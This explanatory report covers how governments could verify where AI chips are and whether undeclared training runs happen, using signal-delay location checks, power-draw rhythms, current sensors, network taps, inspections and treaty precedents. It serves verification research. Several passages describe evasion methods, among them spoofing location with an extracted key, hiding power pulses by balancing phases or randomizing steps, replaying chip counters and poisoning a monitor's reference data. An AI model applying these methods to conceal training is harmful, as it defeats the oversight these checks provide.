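Suppose a company says its chip is in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from it in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km of the server, because light cannot travel farther than that and back in 5 milliseconds. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The real delay would be longer, because signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum.

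A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because an operator can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. A slow reply is ambiguous because the operator or a busy network could have delayed it. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key as the main weakness. If someone extracts it, a computer in Malaysia can answer on behalf of a chip in China.

According to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), engineers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s, but US law does not yet require them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls has very limited resources and would otherwise have to follow each chip through many companies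 and countries.

The industry's public and private statements differ on whether such checks are possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

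The bill would let the Commerce Department decide whether to require signals from chips, inspections, or statements from companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, which would let an operator move equipment before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is standard in arms control, where inspectors rely on short notice. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill does not require chips to include a kill switch or to stop working outside a permitted area.

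By mid-November 2026, senators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill. Rehman expected the final text in December.

Even if the bill passes, it would cover only a minority of the chips that matter for undeclared training. The House version applies to chips that companies export or move within a foreign country, but Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. The bill would also still let Chinese customers rent chips in data centers outside China, which current export rules generally allow. In both cases, the chips would be where their owners said they were, so checking their location would not reveal an undeclared training run.

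Chips already in service are harder to bring under control than new ones. For an international agreement, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if every new chip then goes to a monitored site, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. But a chip missed at that point can keep working for years, and 10^26 operations produce the same model on old chips as on new ones.

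## Telling training from other computing by electrical and electromagnetic signals

Buildings, electricity bills and chip counts can show that a site could train a model, but not that it has done so. Training differs from serving a model to customers mainly in its timing. During training, thousands of chips compute and exchange data in step, so the whole site's power demand rises and falls with them.

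### Chips in step

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases in each training step. First, every chip works on its own share of the data at high power. Then all the chips exchange results, which takes much less power, and none can start the next step until the exchange is over. Chips that serve customers each work through their own queue of requests, so the rises and falls in their power use mostly cancel out.

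Suppose each of 100,000 H100s drops by 30% of its rated 700 watts, or 210 watts. If they all drop together, the site's demand falls by

100,000 × 210 W = 21 MW

If they drop at unrelated moments, the typical variation grows only with the square root of the number of chips:

√100,000 × 210 W ≈ 66 kW

At a site that draws 140 MW, the first is a swing of 15% and the second is 0.05%. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) likewise reports that training on very large clusters causes repeated facility-wide fluctuations and that inference does not create similar patterns.

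The 30% figure comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which models training demand using published measurements. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives a much deeper drop of 80% for an H100 that stops computing to communicate, with the example of a 50,000-chip job that falls from 35 MW to 7 MW. In the rack recording the paper used for testing, the largest dips came about every 22 seconds.

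*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) used recordings of three smaller jobs, two of them made on eight chips and doubled to represent 16.

| Job | Time between dips | Size of the swing |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run (Ko and Zhu's model) | 0.7 to 2 s | About 30% |
| Fine-tuning a language model with 70 billion weights, 16 H100s | 10 s | 2.3 to 2.5 kW, or 21% to 22% of the chips' rated power |
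| Training a language model with 8 billion weights, 16 H100s | 13 s | 7.4 to 8.1 kW, or about 70% |
| Training a small diffusion model (a type often used to generate images), 16 H100s | 16 s | 4.5 kW, or 40% |

The interval between pulses depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step and the connections between chips, so a verifier cannot know it in advance. The swing is also a smaller share of the power measured at the meter, because the power used by fans, processors and cooling does not follow the training steps. In the fine-tuning job, the 10-second pulse came to only about 9% of what the cluster would draw at its meter.

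### Detecting the rhythm at the meter

Ordinary electricity meters miss the rhythm of training's power draw because they typically record energy use every 15 minutes or every hour. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates what a better meter could do at the point where power enters a data center.

The method cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame. It then looks for the strongest signal whose frequency changes only slowly from frame to frame, because the rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links clog. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm wandered by about 0.4 cycles a second. The tracking method detected at least 96% in every case.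 It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, and its detection rate fell to 33% at one reading a second.

The false alarm rate was 1% for each five-minute window. With 288 windows in a day, an innocent site would set off about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran a test that combined the evidence from a whole day, and it raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

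All of these results come from simulated data. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. They also searched only for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. The three jobs that Parshall used repeat more slowly, every 10 to 16 seconds, so the method as tested could miss the main rhythm of similar runs. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames.

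Ordinary computing other than training can also cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues mention scientific programs that run in loops, large batches of inference that no customer is waiting for, and a power controller on one chip that produced its own oscillation.

### How far away the swings are visible

Parshall tested how far away a very small cluster's pulse could be detected by adding the recorded jobs to real measurements from the Caltech campus. The meters were on a building drawing about 250 kVA (kilovolt-amperes, roughly kilowatts), a part of the campus network drawing 1.2 MVA, and the campus supply, drawing 5.5 MVA.

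The result depended on the wiring. Commercial electricity supplies usually have three live wires, called phases. When all 16 chips were on one phase, Parshall could compare it with the other two, and the better of two detector settings found the language-model jobs in every hour at all three meters. In eight of nine tests without a job, this setting raised 4 to 23 false alarms in 336 hours, where 14 were expected. In the ninth it raised 99, because the campus's ordinary load had changed since the calibration.

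With the load spread evenly across the phases, the pulse mostly disappeared. The fine-tuning job stood out in only one test, at the building's own meter, where the detector found it in 32% of hours. At the campus supply, the detector found neither language-model job more often than it raised false alarms. An operator could therefore hide a small cluster's pulse from the grid by balancing the wiring, which is ordinary good practice.

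At a large site, though, a swing of 21 MW would be obvious at the substation and might be visible much farther away. Ko and Zhu simulated two regional power grids and found that such swings at data centers can set off oscillations across wide areas. They also cite grid monitoring reports that link AI data centers to real oscillations near one cycle a second.

An event in January 2019 gives an idea of the possible detection range. A faulty control system at a Florida power plant made the plant's output swing by about 200 MW every four seconds, though Jensen and colleagues mistakenly attribute the event to an oscillating load. Instruments recorded the effect as far away as New England. Some instruments of this kind plug into an ordinary wall socket, so an observer would not need the data center's permission.

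This is the closest thing to a remote measurement of training, but it has severe limits. The observer must be on the same grid. The Florida swing was nearly ten times the 21 MW in the example, and a swing travels much farther when it matches one of the grid's natural frequencies. An observer who detected a faint oscillation would still have to work out which of thousands of sites caused it.

### Smoothing and disguise

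Grid operators do not want these swings, and the industry is working to remove them. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype for a 10 kW rack that puts a filter and a battery between the chips and the power supply. When the rack's demand suddenly fell by 80%, the power drawn from the grid declined gradually over tens of seconds. With this smoothing, a power swing that repeats every second would largely disappear outside the rack.

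Software can do something similar. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes how the company fills in the valleys and trims the peaks in the power draw of real training jobs on machines it already owned. A developer with nothing to hide may therefore have a smooth power profile, so a verifier could not treat smoothing as evidence of concealment. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Installing either meter requires access to the site.

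The best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found that needs no battery was to vary the amount of work in each step at random. This hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but their day-long test caught 87% of such runs. Irregular steps also make learning less efficient. In a test on a model with 30 million weights, the disguised run needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase is as large for models thousands of times bigger.

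### What chips and cables radiate

Changing electric currents create electromagnetic fields, so in principle a receiver could detect a workload without touching the equipment. Different parts of the equipment produce fields at different frequencies. The logic and memory on a chip switch billions of times a second and emit weak radio waves. The circuits that convert power to the low voltage a chip needs typically switch hundreds of thousands of times a second. The current in the cable feeding the chip rises and falls with the workload. A 600-watt card supplied at 12 volts draws 50 amperes, but the supply and return wires run side by side, so their magnetic fields nearly cancel a short distance away.

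Most of the information about the workload lies at the slow end. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current into a single Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100, and found that the pattern of AI work lay mostly below about 20 kilohertz. Fields at such low frequencies fade fastest, because the cube law for magnetic fields holds up to a distance of

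wavelength ÷ 2π = 15 km ÷ 6.28 ≈ 2.4 km

and only beyond that does the field fall in direct proportion to distance. Radio waves at a billion cycles a second fall in direct proportion from a few centimeters outward.

| Distance | Magnetic field at 20 kHz, as a share of its strength at 1 m | Radio field at 1 GHz, as a share of its strength at 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 1/216 | 1/6 |
| 100 m | One millionth | 1/100 |
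| 1 km | One billionth | 1/1,000 |
| 449 km (GRACE-FO's altitude) | About 1 in 2.6 trillion | 1/449,000 |

Gargiulo and Kulp cite several experiments in which researchers recovered an AI model's design from a chip's emissions at short range. In 2022, Maia and colleagues did this with a $3 sensor held at a graphics card's power cable. In 2026, Horváth and colleagues found that a chip's radiation still leaked information a meter away, through glass, and Xiao and colleagues reported working out models' designs from up to about 6 m away, even through a wall. These researchers were testing ways to steal a model, and they could aim at a particular chip. In a data center, thousands of identical chips would be radiating at once inside metal cabinets, and at 100 m, radio power would be nearly 280 times weaker than at 6 m.

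A rough calculation shows why satellites cannot help. Above 960 megahertz, US rules limit radio emissions from commercial computing equipment to 300 microvolts per meter at a distance of 10 m. The power of a source at this limit is

(field × distance)² ÷ 30 = (0.0003 × 10)² ÷ 30 = 0.3 microwatts

in each megahertz of the spectrum. If all 12,500 servers in a cluster of 100,000 H100s were at the limit, they would together emit just under 4 milliwatts. A single mobile phone can transmit 200. At one gigahertz, a satellite with an antenna 1 m wide at GRACE-FO's altitude would receive signals from an area about 130 km across, with all the phones in it. The slower signals would fare worse still, because the upper atmosphere reflects or absorbs most waves at 20 kilohertz.

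A satellite could not identify a training run by its electromagnetic emissions, and a receiver outside the fence of a large site almost certainly could not either. The method works at distances of about a room's length, where an inspector could just as well clamp a sensor to the power cable.

### Recognizing training on a single chip

Researchers can classify computing work quite accurately with a sensor on the cable. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses the current through its magnetic field. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models in training and inference and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, and they tested it only on models it had not learned from.

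Training stood out mostly because of the optimizer update, when the chip adjusts the weights at the end of a step. Memory speed limits this work, so the rest of the chip idles and the current dips. Inference doesn't adjust weights, so it has no such dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training in disguise. The four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, and the improved classifier still detected three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth was diluted low-rank adaptation, in which the operator trains only a small add-on to the model, in brief updates between long stretches of inference. The classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98%.

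Chips also have built-in counters that can help identify training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine counters on Nvidia chips, which measure things like power, temperature and memory use and can be read by software once a second without slowing the work. Across nine types of chip, they were 98% accurate, but they detected only 43% of training disguised by the most effective method. The larger problem is that the operator controls the software that reads the counters and, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, could replay old readings from permitted work while training something else.

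Accuracy in one laboratory may also not carry over to another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifier, the version hardened against disguises, on new recordings from the same model of chip. The classifier flagged every sample of prefill, the stage of inference when a model reads the user's prompt, as training. A verifier relying on it would have continually accused an honest operator.

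Kimpson tried a different approach, which Scher and Thiergart had proposed. The verifier records the operator's declared work, and a monitor flags anything that looks different, so the monitor needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically within 3 seconds.

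The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is crude because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no alarm in the half hour when the chip was generating text, but that is too short a test to show that the rate would be low at a busy site.

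The approach also fails if the operator can tamper with the reference recordings. The verifier uses some of them to decide how unusual a reading must be to set off the alarm. When Kimpson mixed 18 five-second samples of training into the 340 samples of honest work used for this step, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors therefore have to watch while the recordings are made. They also need to test the alarm now and then by running known training, disguised as they fear a cheater would disguise it, because the sabotaged monitor still caught undisguised training.

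### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and other computing less clear. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference and often takes most of the computing. The chips doing it work through their own queues and don't need to stay synchronized, and a developer can put them on separate servers from the ones that update the weights.

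Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson tested reinforcement learning. The closest case in their recordings is the diluted training that was hardest to detect, because reinforcement learning also consists of short updates between long periods of inference. A verifier might still detect the updates, but would probably underestimate the run by counting only the computing that looks like training. To count the rest, the verifier would have to know what happened to the generated text, which it cannot learn from any power signal.

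Developers can also spread a run over several sites, which makes the power swing at each site smaller and lets the swings happen at different times.

### Sensors and network taps at declared sites

Most of the useful measurements require somebody to install equipment at a site the verifier already knows about.

| Where the sensor is | What it records | Whether the operator must agree |
|---|---|---|
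| On the chip | Built-in counters | Yes, and the operator must also report honestly |
| On the cable to a chip | Current, thousands of times a second | Yes |
| On the supply to the building | Power, at least twice a second | Not if the utility installs the meter on its own side |
| Elsewhere on the grid | Large swings only | No |
| Outside the building | Radio and magnetic emissions | No, but the range is a few meters |
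| On the network cables inside | Data passing between servers | Yes |

These devices are much more like the meters that Madera County requires on wells than like GRACE. They can be precise and they measure one user at a time, but they are of little use unless someone checks that nobody has bypassed them.

Baker and colleagues include analog sensors on chips among their six layers of verification, to add up how much computing each chip has done. These sensors measure physical quantities such as current directly, so the operator's software cannot change the readings. The operator could still change the work the chip does, with the overhead that Gargiulo and Kulp measured.

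*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a more ambitious design that records the computing itself with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Cankaya thinks that knowing the total amount of computing, or how it is split between training and inference, would not be enough to enforce a serious agreement between rival states, because it reveals so little about what the models are doing.

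The copied data would include trade secrets and customers' conversations, so the tap would give the verifier only a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the full records. Later the verifier would pick some of them at random, and the operator would have to enter these into a sealed computer system at the site. The system would check them against the hashes and repeat the computation to see whether the result matched. It would then report only what both sides had agreed to disclose, for example whether the work was training or inference.

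Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to be built from existing parts and ready to install within weeks or months. It would need guards, cameras and wiring inspections, and neither side would trust chips made by the other. Cankaya invites criticism of the paper, which is a draft, and the design has not yet been shown to work in an operating data center.

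It would also produce false alarms. A record that does not match its hash could mean cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. Cankaya warns that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but that operators can cheat safely if they can blame every mismatch on a fault. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring the operator to reveal more, that ends with a finding of either error or intent.

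## From a discrepancy to a proven violation

A measurement that conflicts with the declarations is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove a violation. The verifier needs a second signal that does not share the first one's errors, then an explanation from the operator, then an inspection if the explanation is inadequate. Someone with authority then has to judge whether the operator broke a rule. Hydrologists rarely had to go that far, because no single user is responsible for a shrinking aquifer.

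### Why most flagged buildings would be innocent

Suppose a country has a million large buildings, ten of which hide undeclared AI clusters. A satellite test flags 90% of the hidden sites, a generous assumption for small ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings.

hidden sites flagged = 10 × 0.9 = 9

ordinary buildings flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in 1,100 flagged buildings is a hidden site, even though the test classifies 99% of buildings correctly. This is because the base rate, the share of hidden sites among all buildings tested, is one in 100,000.

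Inspectors would need more than three years to visit them all at the pace of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

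Now suppose the verifier applies another test, equally accurate and independent of the first, to the flagged buildings only, and then a third.

| Tests that all flag the building | Hidden sites left | Ordinary buildings left | Share that are hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

Two tests reduce the list to 108 buildings, which inspectors could visit in a few months. They would still find nothing improper at 12 of every 13 buildings. Each extra test also misses some of the real sites, and three tests together miss nearly three of the ten.

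These gains depend on the two tests making independent errors. A bitcoin mine has both a warm roof and a steady electricity load, so it would probably fail a thermal test and a power test together. If a fifth of the buildings that the first test wrongly flagged also failed the second, 2,000 of them would stay on the list, and only 0.4% of the list would be hidden sites. A missing chip shipment or a report from an employee would be a better second signal because its false alarms have different causes.

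Nuclear test monitoring works this way. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a network of about 300 stations detects the acoustic waves an explosion makes and the particles it releases into the air. An earthquake also produces waves, but not those particles.

The figure of ten hidden sites is an assumption, and nobody knows the true number. If there were 100, 45% of the buildings that failed both tests would be hidden sites. If there were none, about 100 buildings would still fail both tests, and that number would vary by about ten either way by chance. The length of the list is therefore almost no help in telling whether a country has ten hidden sites or none.

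A lead that narrows the search helps more than a slightly better sensor. If a missing shipment points to one hidden site among 1,000 buildings in a district, a building flagged by both tests has about an 89% chance of being that site. Investigators in Jordan started from an even better position, since an estimated 37% of the groundwater that farms pumped in 2019 was unrecorded.

Analysts who study a known site also start with better odds. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) described an experiment that compared thermal images with ordinary ones and with open sources. The analysts concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was now probably operating. They already knew that the building was a reactor, so they only had to determine whether it was on.

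### Asking for an explanation

Baker and colleagues list steps a verifier could take when evidence is ambiguous, from least to most burdensome. The mildest is to ask for an explanation. Many discrepancies have ordinary causes, as when North China's groundwater bulletin left out the deep aquifers, and asking could settle them in a day. Arms control treaties have often set up standing commissions of experts for this purpose.

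A verifier that is not satisfied with the answer can concentrate its ordinary methods on the suspicious site, for instance by sampling more chips or interviewing more staff. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear facility recount its material from scratch. The work is slow and expensive for the operator as well as the verifier, which gives honest operators a reason to keep good records.

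The verifier could then use more intrusive methods, such as getting more than a yes or no from a compliance test or seeing records that are normally withheld from it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the operator's own employees look first and the verifier's staff only later, since direct access to code would expose trade secrets. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, because otherwise a government could split one large violation into a series of small, doubtful ones.

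If the verifier needs a week to process its data, gives the operator two weeks to answer, and needs another week to get inspectors to the site, these steps would take 28 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 29 days to finish a training run of 10^26 operations, and Colossus 2 could finish one in less than three days.

Delay does less damage with groundwater than with AI training. A ministry that closes an illegal well a year late still saves the water the well would have pumped afterwards. Once a model is finished, its developer can copy it, and closing the data center does not remove the copies. Pausing the computing during an investigation would stop training in the meantime, but it would do a lot of harm if the alarm were false.

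### Inspections that nobody requests

Some treaties allow challenge inspections, in which a state that suspects another can demand to inspect a site of its choosing, including one the other state never declared. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, report that states have tended not to use this right when the suspect's patron is a great power. Making an accusation has a downside for the accuser even if it is correct, and a larger one if it is wrong.

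They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. This would remove one political obstacle, but it would make the false positive rate critical. On its own, the satellite test above would trigger 10,000 inspections. An automatic trigger would have to combine several kinds of evidence, or apply only to declared sites, where the base rate is less of a problem.

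Inspectors who got inside would have a harder job than chemical weapons inspectors, because the same cluster can train a medical model and a cyberweapon, while sarin, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, has no civilian use. They also put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers.

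A treaty can reduce the burden of proof by making it an offense to refuse inspection. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear nonproliferation, inspectors may presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has something to hide. For AI, this may be the most practical route from a discrepancy to a finding, because an operator could erase a model before inspectors arrive but would find it hard to deny having kept them out.

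Somebody then has to rule on the case. The IAEA verifies compliance but leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a 41-member council elected by its member states. According to Wasil and colleagues, Syria lost certain rights and privileges under the treaty after it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. The penalty was mild even though a body with authority had made a clear finding.

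An AI tribunal would also have to decide whom to blame when a customer trains a forbidden model on rented chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report. A cloud company that reported the violation would probably be innocent, while one that could have seen it but didn't report it would look complicit. The same reasoning would apply to the government of the country where the chips are.

### Who measures and who judges

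GRACE had institutional advantages that AI monitoring would lack. NASA and its German partners had no stake in any one aquifer, and anyone could download the data, so Long and colleagues could redo Rodell's calculation for northwest India and argue that his central figure was too high. Nobody outside an intelligence agency can do that with a classified image. But no treaty gave the satellite findings any legal force, and India's government could accept them without changing its policy.

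| | GRACE | International inspectorate | Rival states inspecting each other | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | Space agencies and university scientists | Staff of a treaty body | Inspectors from the other side | Each government for itself |
| Who can check the result | Anyone | Member states, within confidentiality rules | The two governments | Usually nobody outside |
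| Access to sites | Not needed | By treaty | By treaty | Without consent |
| Who rules on a violation | Nobody | Member states | The two governments, by negotiation | Each government for itself |

Treaties between two states nearly always use the third model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties inspect each other in 95% of bilateral mechanisms, while 47% of multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

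In the data set, all ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of monitoring come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. A multilateral AI treaty with such clauses would be new. It would also be useful, because hiding a data center from satellites would itself be a violation.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. The US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties START I, New START and the 1987 missile treaty scored between 54 and 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better, since rivals of equal strength could each demand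 inspections of the other.

The scores depend on the chosen weights and measure what a treaty prescribes, not how well it worked. Equal strength also cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the fourth-highest score, 49, even though only one side's program was under inspection.

For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and triggers for further checks to be feasible much sooner than deep access to systems and training data. Recent experience with strict treaties is discouraging too. Rakotoarimanga (2026) explains in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023, and that the expiry of New START on February 5, 2026, ended the last binding transparency rules for American and Russian strategic nuclear forces.

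Baker and colleagues weigh the same choice for AI. A developer can more easily trust a neutral verifier not to steal its secrets. But a new international body takes time to build and has no spies, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. One compromise they mention is a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

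### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed how many inspections a year each would allow. Khrushchev offered three and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments of how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from seismology. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

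A search that finds nothing leaves the same sort of doubt. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a large hidden cluster, and its search would find such a cluster 70% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

A more suspicious government that began at 50% would end at 23% with the same evidence. No measurement can determine whether 7% or 23% is low enough.

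Daley expects opponents of an agreement to exploit this. During the test-ban debate, physicists showed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about rock and construction. Critics of the ban chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject it. A critic of an AI agreement could make the same argument about a cluster on the seabed.

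Secrecy makes the problem worse. Data showing that a training run stayed under a limit might also show how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. Better analysis tools catch more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same data. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying makes states restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and the doubt leads critics to demand more access.

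He suggests two ways to slow the loop. Monitoring equipment should separate information about compliance from all other information and let the inspected side check what left the building. The two sides should also test evasion methods together and publish how uncertain the results are, before their positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

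"We will not prove the negative," Daley writes. His lower standard is to detect significant cheating early enough to respond. Groundwater monitoring never had to meet even that standard, because nobody needed proof that no unrecorded well existed.

### How layers of verification combine

Baker and colleagues try to reach that standard with six largely independent layers:

- security features built into AI chips
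- taps on the network cables between chips
- analog sensors on the chips' power supply
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Besides looking for unreported hours and unreported clusters, each full layer would have to check that the declared computing took place as described and that the models and data obey the rules. Other layers can cover for one that is weak at any of these jobs. If three independent layers each caught half of all violations, together they would catch

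1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Whistleblowers, interviews and human spies are also not fully independent checks, because all three depend on someone talking. A small, loyal team could defeat them all at once.

The number of people involved therefore matters a great deal. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is

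1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94%

With a team of 20 it is only 18%. Most staff would not know that a run was illegal, so the first figure is too high for any real case. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may shrink the teams. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI already drives most of the recent acceleration.

Paying informants could raise the 1%. Wasil and colleagues cite the US securities regulator's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million after their information led to a $415 million settlement in 2016.

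Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and on-site inspections as supplements to the six layers because a determined state could get around them. But evading them can expose a cheat in other ways. For example, few companies know how to build a data center underwater, and any of their employees might talk.

The layers that depend on people could start soon, but the technical ones need years of work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for developing verification hardware that rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

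### Outside detection or declared sites

The main argument for observing from outside is that it needs nobody's consent. It works on states that never joined an agreement and on operators who lie in their declarations. It can also produce evidence the public can examine, such as the thermal photographs of xAI's turbines in Memphis. A government can use it now, before any treaty exists.

The main reason to start from declared sites is the base rate. Suppose verifiers monitor 1,325 known data centers, the upper estimate of those above 10 MW, and ten of them are cheating. With the same 90% detection and 1% false positives, a single test would flag 9 cheats and 13 honest sites, so about four in ten alarms would be real. The verifier also knows whom to ask, and the operator has records to show. Chip tracking would extend the list by following new chips from the factory to a monitored building,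 much as the Americans at Votkinsk watched the gate.

A verifier can learn nothing from declared sites about chips that were already missing when tracking began. Outside detection is most useful for finding these chips, provided that the verifier has leads on where to look. A search of a million roofs mostly finds bitcoin mines and cold stores, whereas a search of the places where a missing shipment might have gone has a reasonable chance of finding it. On present evidence, verifiers should rely mainly on declarations and chip tracking, and use satellites to check the places that the records point to.

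### Where governments and companies stand

By December 2026 no government had agreed to let another verify its AI training. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the two countries agreed in September to create a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. The channel lets each side tell the other what it chooses to, but gives neither a way to check. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US government said both believed humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side explained how this would work.

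In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a US think tank, describes the letter and recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. On November 24, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses checking by oversight, by proof and through infrastructure. They acknowledge that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing.

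Anthropic has gone further than the other companies. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, an arrangement modeled on the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. These evaluators could notice a training run that Anthropic had not reported, but they could not see runs at other companies, and the commitment is voluntary.

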